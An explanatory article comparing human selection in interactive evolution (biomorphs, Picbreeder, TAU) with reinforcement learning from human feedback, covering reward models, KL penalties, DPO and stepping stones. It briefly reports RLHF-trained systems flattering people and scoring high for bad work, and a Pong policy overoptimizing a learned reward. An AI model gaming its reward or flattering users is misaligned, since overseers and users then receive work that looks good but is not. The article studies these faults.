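# Human selection in open-ended search compared with reinforcement learning from human feedback

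## How do interactive evolution and RLHF each use a human choice?

Interactive evolution and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) both use human judgment to steer a computer's search. People use them when they can recognize what they want, such as a handsome picture or a helpful answer, but cannot write it down as a formula. In interactive evolution, a person picks the candidates worth continuing from a set, and the computer breeds the next set from those. In RLHF, people compare outputs of an AI system. Developers fit a second model to the comparisons to predict which outputs people would prefer, then train the system to score well on those predictions. Artists, designers and artificial-life researchers have worked with interactive evolution since the late 1980s. RLHF was developed on simulated robots and Atari games in the 2010s and became widely known as one of the steps that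 turn a raw language model into an assistant.

The methods differ in their selector, the person or model that decides which candidates survive. In interactive evolution a person makes every selection, while in RLHF nearly all are made by a model trained on human judgments that may be months old. Researchers have documented several faults in systems trained with RLHF, including flattery, sameness and high scores for bad work. Whether each fault also appears in interactive evolution depends on whether it comes from the human judgments or from the model of them.

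### Breeding by eye

An evolutionary algorithm works on a population of candidates. Each has a genotype, a list of numbers or symbols, from which the program builds a phenotype, such as a drawing, melody or robot gait. Normally a formula called the fitness function scores every phenotype, the best scorers become parents, and the program copies their genotypes with small random changes (mutation), sometimes mixing two parents (crossover). Takagi (2001), in *Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, a survey of about 250 papers, defined interactive evolution as evolutionary computation with a human user in place of the fitness function. In some systems the user rates each candidate on a scale. In the simplest version, which researchers call simulated breeding, the user only chooses which candidates to keep.

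Takagi traces interactive evolution to the biologist Richard Dawkins, who wrote a program for his 1986 book *The Blind Watchmaker* to show readers how small selections add up to large changes of form. The program grew branching stick figures, called "biomorphs", from nine numerical genes. It displayed a parent surrounded by slightly altered offspring, and the user clicked on the one that would become the next parent. Dawkins recalled eight offspring in *Richard Dawkins reflects on the development of Watchmaker Suite*, which an editor's note corrects to fourteen, while *The Invention of an Algorithmic Biology* (Bullock, 2006) describes a choice among nine drawings. Dawkins later raised the number of genes to sixteen, adding some for symmetry and repeated body segments. This greatly widened the range of forms he could breed, because a user can only choose among forms that the genes can express.

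Karl Sims, at the computer company Thinking Machines, made the idea into a tool for computer graphics. The loop in Sims (1991), in *Artificial Evolution for Computer Graphics*, goes like this:

1. The program generates random genotypes and displays the phenotypes in a grid. Sims used populations of 20 to 40.
2. The user picks one or two of them.
3. If the user picks one, the program copies it gene by gene. Each gene runs from 0 to 1, and with a probability of around 0.2 the program adds a random amount of up to 0.4 in either direction. Sims's plants had 21 genes, so at that rate about four change in each child.
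4. If the user picks two, the program can mate them, usually by taking each gene from one parent or the other at the toss of a coin.
5. The children replace the old population on the screen, and the user picks again.

For images, Sims replaced the fixed list of genes with evolving formulas that compute a colour for every point. A mutation could swap one function for another or wrap an existing formula inside a new one, so the genotype could grow and the space of possible pictures had no preset limit. Sims also explained why such a small population was enough. Genetic algorithms with a written fitness function often keep 100 to 1,000 candidates or more to reduce the risk of settling on a local optimum. When success is a matter of opinion, there is no single best result to miss, and many local optima are interesting.

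The other reason for small populations is that a person has to evaluate the candidates. A screen holds only so many pictures, and users must take sounds or film clips one after another, so memory limits how many they can compare. Users also get tired, a problem researchers call user fatigue. Takagi put the usual maximum at 10 or 20 generations. Twenty generations of twenty pictures come to 400 candidates, fewer than many genetic algorithms evaluate in a single generation. Takagi's maximum is a rule of thumb, and determined users exceed it, but it gives the right order of magnitude.

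Within that limit, the method seems to help some people more than others. In one set of experiments that Takagi reviews, subjects lit a computer-generated figure to convey a given mood, either by setting three virtual lights by hand or by picking from evolved arrangements. Picking gave a significant advantage to people with little or no lighting experience, but not to experienced designers, who had an explicit intention and could act on it directly.

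Engineers who wanted a system to suit human taste had commonly built a model of that taste and put it into the optimizer. Takagi called this the analytical approach and thought it difficult because people's preferences are hard to model accurately. Interactive evolution instead put the person into the loop as a black box. RLHF returns to modelling preferences, with far larger networks and far more data.

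### Training on predicted preferences

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Someone has to define the reward, which is hard for most tasks worth doing. In RLHF, the reward comes from human feedback. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) dates its modern form to two 2011 papers on learning from preferences, though the name came later. In earlier, more direct schemes, a person gave rewards while the machine practised. These schemes had a worse form of the fatigue problem, because a program needs thousands of hours of play to learn an Atari game, more than anyone will sit through.

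Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, got round this by running three processes at once. In the first, the system being trained acts in its simulated world. Researchers call this system the policy and think of it as a probability distribution over outputs. In the second, a person watches pairs of one- to two-second clips of the policy's behaviour and says which is better, that they are equal, or that they can't be compared. Every usable answer goes into a database. The third process fits a network, the reward model, to all the answers collected so far, and the policy trains on the rewards this network predicts.

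A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a behaviour for which no reward function existed, from 900 comparisons that the paper's authors made in less than an hour. On eight simulated robot tasks that did have a true reward, training on about 700 human comparisons per task nearly matched ordinary training on that reward. Contractors judged six of these tasks, taking three to five seconds over a typical pair, and an author judged the other two. Results on Atari games were less consistent. After 5,500 human comparisons, the system equalled or beat ordinary training on some games but never got past the first level of Qbert. In all these experiments, people judged less than 1% of what the policy did.

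InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 adaptation of its language model GPT-3, made RLHF famous. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote example answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine machine-written answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model on the rankings. The fine-tuned model then answered 31,000 prompts without human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization adjusted the fine-tuned model towards higher scores. Labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

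The reward model predicted the preferences of the labelers whose choices it was trained on about 72% of the time, and those of other labelers about 70% of the time. The labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so on this measure the model predicted a labeler's preferences roughly as well as another labeler would have.

### From choices to scores

A comparison says that A beat B. A reward model has to output a number for each. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which supposes that every output has a hidden score r and that the chance of a person preferring A to B depends only on the gap:

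P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two outputs with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring output a 73% chance, a gap of 2 gives it 88%, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. Adding ten points to every score leaves the gaps unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the contractors' own answers averaged 0.

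Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because the formula otherwise implies that they never make mistakes when the difference is large enough. With this adjustment, a difference of 1 gives a prediction of 71% instead of 73%, and the prediction never exceeds 95%, however large the difference.

Nothing in this requires pairs. When a person picks one output from n, the natural extension is the Plackett–Luce model:

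P(pick i) = exp(r(i)) / (exp(r(1)) + exp(r(2)) + … + exp(r(n)))

With n = 2, this model reduces to Bradley–Terry. A complete ranking can be modeled as a series of such picks, first the best of all the options, then the best of those remaining, until none are left. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) notes that the standard RLHF framework is compatible with this model when several ranked answers are available. A click on a grid of biomorphs can therefore be used to train a reward model, provided that the program records which other biomorphs were on the screen.

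The formula assumes that the odds of a user choosing one candidate over another don't depend on what else is displayed. This assumption fits breeding poorly because a brood contains near-twins. If a user likes two almost identical pictures equally, each gets about half the clicks that either would have got alone, so the model underestimates how attractive both are.

Once there is a reward model, the policy has to be moved towards high scores without moving so far that the scores stop meaning anything. The reward model learned from outputs of the starting policy, and it is on outputs of that kind that its predictions are reliable. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty from the reward. The penalty is b times the KL divergence between the new policy and the starting one, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Rafailov and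 colleagues, following earlier work, give the exact solution to this trade-off:

new probability of y = (starting probability of y) × exp(r(y)/b) / Z

Here Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula multiplies each output's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. The larger b is, the closer the policy stays to its starting point. Suppose the starting policy gives a certain answer once in a million tries, and this answer scores 5 points above everything else. With b = 0.5, its probability rises to about 2%. An answer with a starting probability of zero stays at zero, whatever its score. In practice, nobody can compute Z because it is a sum over all possible texts, so developers use reinforcement learning to approximate the solution.

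### One pick, followed through both methods

The larger version of Dawkins's screen shows a parent and fourteen offspring, and the user clicks on one of the fifteen pictures. If all fifteen were equally likely to be chosen, the click carries log2(15), or 3.9 bits of information; if some were likelier than others, it carries less on average. The click also implies fourteen pairwise results, since the chosen picture beat each of the others, but it leaves the remaining 91 pairs unsettled. Together, the fourteen results carry much less information than fourteen separate comparisons, which could carry up to 14 bits. Ouyang and colleagues met the same effect in practice. When they shuffled all the pairs from each ranking into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they then treated each ranking as one item.

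In interactive evolution, the user's click only selects the parent of the next screen. Altered copies of the chosen genotype fill the other fourteen places, and the program discards the rejected pictures without using the rejections to guide later screens. The program has no measure of whether the new pictures are better or worse than the old ones, so it relies on the user's next click. Choosing one of fifteen pictures on each of twenty screens provides at most 78 bits of information, all of it used to get from one screen to the next.

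An RLHF system would store the click along with all fifteen pictures. At first its reward model gives every picture the same score, so it predicts that each has a 1/15 chance of being picked. Fitting the Plackett–Luce formula to the click applies an upward gradient of 14/15 to the chosen picture's score and a downward gradient of 1/15 to each of the others. One click changes little, but after thousands of them the reward model has learned which features go with being chosen and can score pictures that nobody has seen.

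Suppose the reward model gives pictures like the chosen one a score of 1 and pictures like the other fourteen a score of 0, and the starting policy draws all fifteen equally often. At b = 1, the best policy under the penalty draws the favourite 16% of the time, which is exactly how often the person would pick it under the Plackett–Luce formula. The share rises to 35% at b = 0.5 and 99.9% at b = 0.1. The person's taste is the same in all three cases, so the developers' setting for b determines whether the policy reflects the spread of human choices or produces the favourite almost every time.

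Stored judgments have a drawback because they concern past outputs. Christiano and colleagues tried collecting all their comparisons at the start of training. In the table-tennis game Pong, the policy then sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless identical rallies. This is overoptimization, in which the policy scores higher on the learned reward but does worse at the real aim. They concluded that people need to keep judging while the policy learns. Ouyang and colleagues also describe repeatedly collecting new comparisons and training new reward models, although most of their own comparisons were of outputs from the policy before reinforcement learning.

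### RLHF beside newer training signals

RLHF is now one of several ways to supply a reward. People still use a reward model to save human labour. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that the model provides the reward so that people need to judge only occasionally, and that further feedback can update the model as the policy changes.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, does away with the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula for the best policy around, so that it gives the reward in terms of the policy:

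r(y) = b × log(new probability of y / starting probability of y) + b × log Z

Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z cancels. The resulting loss trains the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without drawing new answers from the policy during training. The policy's own probabilities now encode a reward model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists simpler implementation and steadier training among DPO's advantages. According to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), DPO has become a standard alternative for models whose weights are public.

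Other methods change who or what judges the outputs. In Constitutional AI, which that overview also covers, a model criticizes and revises its own outputs against written principles, and its critiques serve as the training signal. People write the principles and compare far fewer outputs, so the result depends heavily on how good the principles are. For tasks with a checkable answer, including much of mathematics and programming, developers can replace preferences with a verifiable reward, which a program determines by running the code or checking the number. This doesn't work for tone, taste or tact, where the signal still has to come from people's preferences or a model's imitation of them.

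### Picking variants from a trained generator

Pick-a-variant systems still show users a screen of variants, as Dawkins's program did, but they have changed how the variants are generated. The clearest example is *Deep Interactive Evolution* (Bontrager, Lin and colleagues, 2018), which replaced the hand-designed genes with a neural network trained on images of shoes, faces or chairs. The network turns any list of 20 numbers into a plausible picture. The user sees 20 pictures, selects any number of them, and sets the amount of mutation with a slider. The program keeps the selected lists, fills most of the empty places with crosses between them, and adds two random lists to keep introducing new features. With the network trained on shoes, nearly every candidate is at least recognizably a shoe, so users should waste fewer of their limited generations on useless pictures.

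Sixteen volunteers tried to recreate a target picture over at least ten generations. Many came close to a target shoe within a few rounds, but most reproduced only a few characteristics of a target face. Some lost their best picture because the program mutates even the selected pictures before showing them again and keeps no list of past favourites. The pictures also tended to develop visual flaws as a session went on. Bontrager and colleagues suspected that repeated breeding pushed the generator's input numbers outside the range it was trained on. Their system relied on the user's judgement alone to limit this kind of drift, whereas RLHF uses a KL penalty.

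A person can also steer evolution by repeatedly changing the fitness function, without ever choosing parents. In the game NERO, which the textbook chapter *Interactive Neuroevolution* discusses, players train teams of simulated robots by placing obstacles and moving sliders that reward or punish behaviours such as approaching an enemy. The program then selects robots using the resulting formula. Takagi would have counted the game as interactive evolution only under the broader of his two definitions, which includes any evolutionary system with an interactive interface.

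### Why open-ended search brought people in

Bontrager's volunteers had a target, but open-ended search is meant to keep producing new and worthwhile things, with no fixed goal at which it stops. It is modeled on natural evolution, which has produced new forms of life for billions of years without a specification for any of them. Researchers in artificial life have long tried to write programs that do something similar, but they have struggled to define "worthwhile". A program can produce endless novelty by generating noise. To keep only the novelty that matters, it needs a criterion, and nobody has a satisfactory formula for being interesting.

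*EvoCraft* (Grbic, Palm and colleagues, 2020) introduced a tool for evolving structures in the block-building game Minecraft. It argues that interactive evolution suits subjective or ill-defined qualities, such as beauty, complexity and open-endedness, because people can often recognise them at a glance. In the trials, one author picked a favourite structure in each of 30 generations. The program used that choice directly as the fitness score, giving the chosen structure 1 and all others 0. In three runs, the instruction was to choose whatever looked most interesting. In a fourth, it was to build a waterfall, and the experimenter arrived at something like one by favouring structures with water in them.

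The same paper shows a written criterion failing. Evolution with an automatic fitness function easily grew a structure towards a set point, but it found no moving machine when movement was rewarded. Even the simplest flying machine in Minecraft needs several special blocks in the right arrangement, and presumably a half-finished one stays still and gets no reward. A person might have noticed a promising half-finished machine, but the paper does not test this. Its human-guided runs never attempted a moving machine, so the paper is stronger evidence against simple formulas than for human selection. Grbic and colleagues also acknowledge that human selection suffers from bias, fatigue and limited exploration of the space. They expect mixed systems with partial human intervention to be more practical.

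A human-steered open-ended system is an open-ended search directed by people's choices, made either directly or through a model of them. The best-known example is Picbreeder, a website where users bred pictures from one another's results. Christiano and colleagues cited it in their 2017 paper on RLHF as earlier work on optimizing by human preference.

Interactive evolution and RLHF handle a user's change of mind differently. *Aesthetic Selection*, a short piece on the biologist Tom Ray's website, calls the criteria of people who use Sims's system "whimsical" and observes that they change with each generation, as new pictures suggest new goals. A user who set out to breed a face can see a car in the fourth generation and pursue that instead. The next generation reflects the new goal immediately because only the latest pick counts. A reward model fitted to all of that user's choices would treat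 the early ones, made in pursuit of a face, as equally good evidence of what the user wants now.

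## What has human selection without a fixed goal produced?

Picbreeder, a website for breeding pictures, is the best-documented case of people steering a search wherever they liked. Kenneth Stanley's research group at the University of Central Florida opened it in August 2007. The site had no goal of its own. *Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011) describes its design and first three years. Stanley and others have since used the pictures to argue that setting a target can itself stop a search from finding good things.

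### How Picbreeder draws and breeds

There are about 10 to the power of 1.4 million possible colour pictures of 500 by 400 pixels, and nearly all of them look like static. Picbreeder avoids most of the static by giving each picture its own small neural network, called a compositional pattern-producing network, or CPPN. For each pixel, the program feeds the network the pixel's x and y coordinates and its distance from the centre, and the network returns the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness.

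Each node in the network adds up its weighted inputs and applies one of five functions to the sum: sine, cosine, Gaussian, sigmoid or identity (which leaves the sum unchanged). A Gaussian gives the same value for x and −x, so anything the network computes only from such a node has left-right symmetry. A sine rises and falls repeatedly, which produces stripes and other repeated parts.

Picbreeder breeds its networks with an algorithm called NEAT (neuroevolution of augmenting topologies), which starts with small networks and adds structure over generations. The first networks had one hidden node and five connections. Mutations change the connection weights and occasionally add a node or a connection, but never remove one. NEAT numbers each new part when it first appears so that it can line up the matching parts of two parents before mixing them. By 2010 the average published picture came from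 a network of about 50 nodes and 147 connections.

The user sees 15 pictures, selects one to 14 of them as parents, and gets 15 offspring. A slider sets the size of the mutations, and a button goes back to earlier generations. Users publish results they like, and the site keeps each picture and its network indefinitely. Anyone can then branch from a published picture. The program copies its network, fills the new user's first screen with its offspring, and leaves the original unchanged, so people with conflicting tastes can evolve the same picture in different directions.

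Branching also avoids user fatigue, because nobody has to start from nothing. Secretan and colleagues describe one landscape that took 40 generations to breed from scratch and another that took only 14, because it branched from an existing landscape and inherited its shoreline, skyline and general layout.

### Three years of pictures

By August 2010, users had made more than 155,000 selections and published over 7,500 pictures on the site, 88.1% of which branched from earlier ones. The session that produced a published picture lasted 20 generations on average, about the limit Takagi gave for a user's patience, and the median was 11. The average picture had 151 generations behind it, including the sessions of all its ancestors. Users had bred faces, animals, landscapes and planets, although Secretan and colleagues conceded that the site could not match expert artists.

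When Secretan and colleagues let the program pick parents at random for a similar number of generations, the pictures had structure but didn't resemble anything familiar. The evidence is a panel of examples rather than a measurement, but it suggests that human selection mattered and that the encoding alone doesn't produce faces and planets.

Visitors could also rate pictures. Pictures with at least three ratings averaging 3 or more counted as top-rated, and 763 qualified. Only 15 of these (1.97%) had taken 20 generations or fewer. Secretan and colleagues inferred that a person working alone would probably not have reached the rest, which seems fair. But almost every picture on the site had a long ancestry, so this doesn't show that more generations make a better picture. Top-rated pictures averaged 154 generations, compared with 151 for all pictures. Among pictures with any rating, the correlation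 between rating and generations was 0.088, so the number of generations accounts for less than 1% of the variation in ratings.

Ratings were also a poor guide to which pictures would lead to other top-rated ones. Most top-rated pictures did not have top-rated parents. A top-rated picture had about four times as many top-rated children as the average picture (0.37 against 0.09), but about four times as many users had branched from it (1.09 against 0.27), so the number of top-rated children per branching user was about the same. Top-rated pictures may have had more attention because the front page displayed them. If the site had kept only top-rated pictures, it would have deleted the parents of many later ones.

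Fewer people account for these figures than the site's 85,000 visits suggest. The ten most prolific users published over half of the top-rated pictures, and one person published more than 2,500 pictures, about a third of the collection. The median active user influenced no other user through branching. The totals include the researchers' own 827 pictures but exclude series that users abandoned, perhaps because they disliked the results. The published statistics therefore cannot show how often a session on Picbreeder produced anything worth keeping.

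### The road to the Skull

The site's best-known picture is a grey skull. It appeared after 74 generations, so the users along its lineage together saw about 1,100 pictures. *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation* (Woolley and Stanley, 2011) shows its ancestors from generations 12, 20, 36 and 49. They look like such things as a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. A person who wanted a skull would have had no reason to pick a doughnut. According to Woolley and Stanley, the users picked these pictures because they found them appealing in their own right.

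Researchers in open-endedness call the doughnut a stepping stone, meaning a result that leads to a later, valuable one without resembling it. If nobody can tell in advance which results will become stepping stones, it makes sense to archive everything that somebody found interesting and let others start from it.

Tracing a lineage backwards from a famous picture can be misleading, though. Every picture on the site has simple ancestors, and most simple shapes look nothing like a skull. The Skull's history shows that an indirect route existed and that people found it, but not how many other doughnuts led nowhere.

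### Turning discoveries into targets

Woolley and Stanley then tried to breed six Picbreeder images again, this time on purpose. They used the same kind of network and the same mutation code, but replaced the user with a formula that scored how closely each candidate's pixels, and the differences between neighbouring pixels, matched the target. They raised the population from 15 to 150 and made 20 attempts at each image, with up to 30,000 generations per attempt. They counted an attempt as a success if it scored above 0.75 out of 1, a threshold they judged by eye to give a reasonable likeness.

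| Target | Original generations | Original functions / connections | Successes out of 20 | Mean generations when successful | Mean functions / connections when successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 6 / 5 | 14 | 3,774 | 19.5 / 23.4 |
| Crescent | 12 | 7 / 7 | 11 | 3,500 | 20.3 / 26.4 |
| Eye | 12 | 10 / 16 | 1 | 4,840 | 18 / 24 |
| Warp | 5 | 9 / 12 | 0 | – | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 25 / 75 | 0 | – | – |
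| Skull | 74 | 23 / 57 | 0 | – | – |

Each failed attempt to evolve the Skull went through 4.5 million candidates, about 4,000 times as many as the original users saw. Woolley and Stanley argued that the fault lay with the target, not with NEAT or CPPNs, which had already produced the Skull once. A formula that rewards likeness to a skull discards images that look like something else, such as a doughnut, even if they could lead to a skull.

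Woolley and Stanley's scoring formula may partly explain their poor results. Under it, a feature that is wrong by 1 on the formula's scale counts as an error of 0.99, and one that is wrong by 0.5 still counts as 0.92, so halving a large mistake barely improves the score. But the user who bred the Eye went through several pictures that looked nothing like an eye, and Woolley and Stanley argued that a more accurate measure of likeness would have penalized those pictures even more. They also tested whether the formula could guide a search. When evolution was given the correct wiring for the Simple image and had only five weights left to tune, it succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts. That test covered only the easiest target, though, and the formula might fail on harder ones for reasons unrelated to stepping stones.

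The other reply is that Picbreeder's users found the Skull by luck. They only had to find something interesting, while the automated search had to find one particular picture, chosen after users had already found it. That is a much harder task for any method. Woolley and Stanley anticipated this objection and answered that Picbreeder's real achievement was its steady supply of interesting pictures, of which the Skull is one. On this view, we should judge a search by the range of things it finds. That is a reasonable standard for open-ended search, but it changes the claim. The experiment then compares two different tasks, so it can't be used to measure how much adding a target harms a search that is otherwise doing the same task.

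Woolley and Stanley thought the successes were more worrying than the failures, because the networks that reached the simple images were two to four times the size of the originals. They attributed this to targets rewarding piecemeal fixes, each of which adds some structure. However, the best networks from the attempts they illustrated had 15 to 34 connections whatever the target image, which is more than the 7 the Crescent needed but far fewer than the 57 in the original Skull. The search seems to have settled at a similar network size for every target, so part of the excess may come from the algorithm's settings and the thousands of extra generations.

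A year later, *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) made the milder claim that the same result "hints at the potential for missed opportunities" when people rely on objective-based search alone. The evidence supports this claim better than the earlier one.

### Inside the networks

Researchers have also studied whether pictures bred by people are easier to build on. In *The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System*, Huizinga, Stanley and Clune (2017) took 13 Picbreeder networks, changed the weight of one connection at a time, and labelled how the picture changed. In *Spotlight Casting Shadow*, some connections changed only the size of the object, some only its shadow, and some only the spotlight. Others resized the object and its shadow together, as if the object were casting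 it. Biologists call this pattern canalization. Mutations become likely to change a body in some ways, such as lengthening both legs, and unlikely to change it in others, such as lengthening only one. This makes a lineage more evolvable, because more of its mutants are worth having.

All 13 networks had some canalized features, and these could persist over many generations. One connection controlled the size of a keyhole in a picture of a doorknob. Sixty-one generations later it controlled the size of the object in *Spotlight Casting Shadow*, and 35 generations after that, the size of a standing man.

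Huizinga and colleagues suggest that users bring this about without seeing the networks. A user who likes the doorknob may well pick a version with a bigger keyhole, but is unlikely to pick one with scattered pixel changes. Networks that turn mutations into coherent changes therefore leave more descendants. By contrast, a search for a target picture can benefit from scattered pixel changes if they improve the score.

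The sample favours this account because 12 of the 13 networks came from the most branched pictures on the site, and the researchers noticed the thirteenth because its parts looked distinct. The labels are also subjective, although paid strangers who labelled one network mostly agreed with them. Even within the sample, most connections in the network behind a picture called *Dolphin* each changed the eye, snout, head and water at once.

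Huizinga and colleagues also tested all 9,585 networks in their copy of the database and found them slightly more modular and hierarchical than networks grown by random mutation from the same parents. Modularity and hierarchy each had a statistically significant but tiny correlation with a network's number of direct descendants (0.026 for modularity and 0.037 for hierarchy). The random networks had no selection, so the comparison supports the idea that selection organizes networks, but it does not show that selection without a goal does so better than selection with one.

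*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks evolved on Picbreeder without a fixed goal with networks trained to reproduce their images. The new networks learned to draw Picbreeder's skull, butterfly and apple by gradient descent, the standard training method for neural networks, which repeatedly adjusts every weight a little to reduce the error. The copies looked identical to the originals, but the networks that produced them were very different inside. In the evolved skull network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and single weights control features such as the height of the mouth or whether the skull winks. In the trained copy, symmetry appears only at the output, and changing almost any weight distorts the face.

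Kumar and colleagues call the second pattern a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network stores one idea, such as the shape of an eye socket, separately for the left and the right. It is entangled because changing one feature disturbs others that ought to be independent. Kumar and colleagues attribute the difference to the order in which features were discovered. In the Skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared between generations 20 and 36, before there was any skull, and everything later was built on it. Gradient descent instead trained the network directly to match the image's pixels.

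The difference persisted in a more conventional type of network, and when weights were changed in random combinations instead of one at a time, so it doesn't seem to be an artefact of the method. But the evidence comes from three images, and the two procedures differed in much more than whether they had a target. The evolved network grew from a few nodes, while gradient descent started with a full-sized network of random weights. Gradient descent also had only one picture to match, and nothing rewarded its network for being easy to modify, whereas the Skull's ancestors had to produce attractive mutants for dozens of generations.

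Kumar and colleagues hypothesize that large AI models trained towards fixed objectives have the same fault. The evidence is indirect. GPT-3, for example, could add up pencils, pens and erasers but gave the wrong total for chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 got both right, but Kumar and colleagues reply that a model can answer correctly and still be fractured inside. That may be true, but then correct answers can't count against the hypothesis, and researchers will have to test it by looking inside the models. None of the picture experiments involved a reward model, so they don't bear directly on RLHF.

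### Do targets do the harm?

Gradient descent reached all three images that Kumar and colleagues used as targets, including the Skull and the Butterfly. This is a problem for the strong reading of Woolley and Stanley's result. But when Kumar and colleagues ran gradient descent on the sparse wiring that evolution had produced for the Skull, all three attempts got stuck. Gradient descent worked once they converted the wiring into a standard layered network with the same functions available. So whether a target is reachable depends on the search method and the encoding as well as on the target.

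Evolution toward a target can also do better if it keeps a wider variety of results. A quality-diversity algorithm keeps the best example found of each of many different kinds. The best-known one, MAP-Elites, divides the possible results into niches and lets a candidate compete only with others in its own niche, so an odd-looking picture can survive even if it scores badly overall. Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret (2019), in *Are quality diversity algorithms better at generating stepping stones than objective-based search?*, returned to the problem of recreating user-bred images and found that this approach matched them better than ordinary objective-based search. The formula still rewarded likeness to the target and no person chose among the candidates, but the algorithm kept more than the current leaders.

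*MAP-Elites enables Powerful Stepping Stones and Diversity for Modular Robotics* (2020) compared MAP-Elites with two objective-based searches, one of which also rewarded diversity. MAP-Elites evolved the best-performing robots, and the ancestors of those robots covered more of the search space than the ancestors in the other searches. The variety and quality of a robot's ancestors also predicted how well the search would perform.

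*Can the Problem-Solving Benefits of Quality Diversity Be Obtained Without Explicit Diversity* (2023) points out that most studies compare quality-diversity search with methods that optimize a single score, and few compare it with methods that optimize several objectives. Some of the benefit of quality-diversity search may therefore come from using more than one score, whether or not the search keeps a large archive.

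All this leaves me fairly confident about the archive and much less so about the absence of a goal.

Woolley and Stanley's automated runs differed from Picbreeder in several ways at once. They had a target, used a formula instead of people to select, and had no collection of other users' results to branch from. The quality-diversity results suggest that much of the runs' poor performance came from discarding stepping stones. Picbreeder kept its stepping stones because users published whatever they liked, and others could build on it.

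The encoding is also partly responsible for these results. Gaussian functions and the distance from the centre make it easy to draw symmetrical, centred things such as faces, planets and apples. People picking among random pixels would not have found such images, however free they were to change their minds.

The people contributed their judgment of which results were worth keeping. MAP-Elites runs without that judgment, so its designers have to decide beforehand which differences count. But human judgment may not help much once the goal is fixed. Woolley and Stanley report that users who came to Picbreeder wanting a particular picture often found it frustrating, and that breeding the Skull again by hand is virtually impossible, though they give no counts. Bontrager's volunteers had similar trouble with their target faces. No test kept the open-ended search but removed the people until 2026,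 when a replication of Picbreeder used AI models as the selectors.

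## What changes when interactive evolution learns a model of its user?

Picbreeder's users made every selection themselves, but researchers had been trying since the early 1990s to automate some of this work. They trained a user model to predict one user's choices, then used its predictions to guide evolution. A user model serves the same function as a reward model, so a system that has one shares RLHF's basic design, even though it breeds candidates instead of training a policy. The important distinction is therefore whether selection comes directly from a person or from a learned model, and interactive evolution includes systems of both kinds.

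### User models before RLHF

In *Towards Automated Artificial Evolution for Computer-generated Images*, Baluja, Pomerleau and Jochem (1994) trained five kinds of neural network on a user's preferences. They then used the networks to evolve pictures like those that users had bred interactively, with mixed results. Their technical report on the project, *Simulating User's Preferences* (1993), came out 24 years before the RLHF experiments on Atari games.

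In 1996 Biles and colleagues trained neural networks as raters for GenJam, a program that breeds jazz solos, to reduce the number of candidates a person had to judge. In 2005 Llorà and colleagues, working on what they called active interactive genetic algorithms, had users pick the better of two candidates instead of scoring each one. Gong, Yao and Yuan (2009), in *Interactive Genetic Algorithms with Individual Fitness not Assigned by Human*, review both projects and warn that a poor user model misleads the search. Their own system worked out how strongly users felt about a design from how quickly they sorted it into a "satisfactory" or "unsatisfactory" set, without using a user model.

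Schmidt and Lipson (2006) evolved a population of networks to imitate the user. They chose the next pair of designs to show using an algorithm that treats the user as a hidden system and evolves tests to probe it. Later researchers credited them with the first use of a user model to drive interactive evolution, though Baluja and colleagues had done something very similar over a decade earlier. In their work on RLHF, Christiano and colleagues cite a 2006 paper by Machwe and Parmee on machine learning in interactive evolutionary design.

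Engineers already used approximate models to stand in for slow evaluations. Jin (2005), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Fitness Approximation in Evolutionary Computation*, gives the example of airflow simulations that take more than ten hours to evaluate a single design, and he treats a tired human judge as another evaluator to approximate. He also recommends sending some candidates back to the original evaluator, because a search that relies on the model alone is likely to settle on a candidate that scores well only under the model. Yet both of the works he cites on modelling a human judge appear in his list of systems that never went back to the original evaluator.

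### How TAU learns from picks

Hornby and Bongard (2012), in *Accelerating Human-Computer Collaborative Search through Learning Comparative and Predictive User Models*, describe a system that does go back. They called it The Approximate User, or TAU, and its loop runs as follows:

1. The program shows a grid of designs, 15 in the largest version. The first grid is random.
2. The user selects the best ones. The program records that each selected design beat each rejected one, so three picks out of 15 give 36 preferences.
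3. The program trains three small neural networks, each with seven hidden units, on all the preferences so far.
4. It breeds a population five times the size of the grid for 25 generations, and the networks decide which designs survive. A rule that makes offspring compete with similar designs preserves some variety.
5. It shows the user a selection of the results, and the loop starts again.

With a grid of 15, step 4 goes through roughly 1,900 designs, so the user sees less than 1% of them.

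TAU stores the user's preferences as a graph, with designs as points and an arrow from each preferred design to the one rejected. It treats preferences as transitive, so if the user preferred G to C on one screen and C to D on an earlier one, it infers a preference for G over D, although the user never compared them. In Hornby and Bongard's example, five recorded preferences among six designs imply four more.

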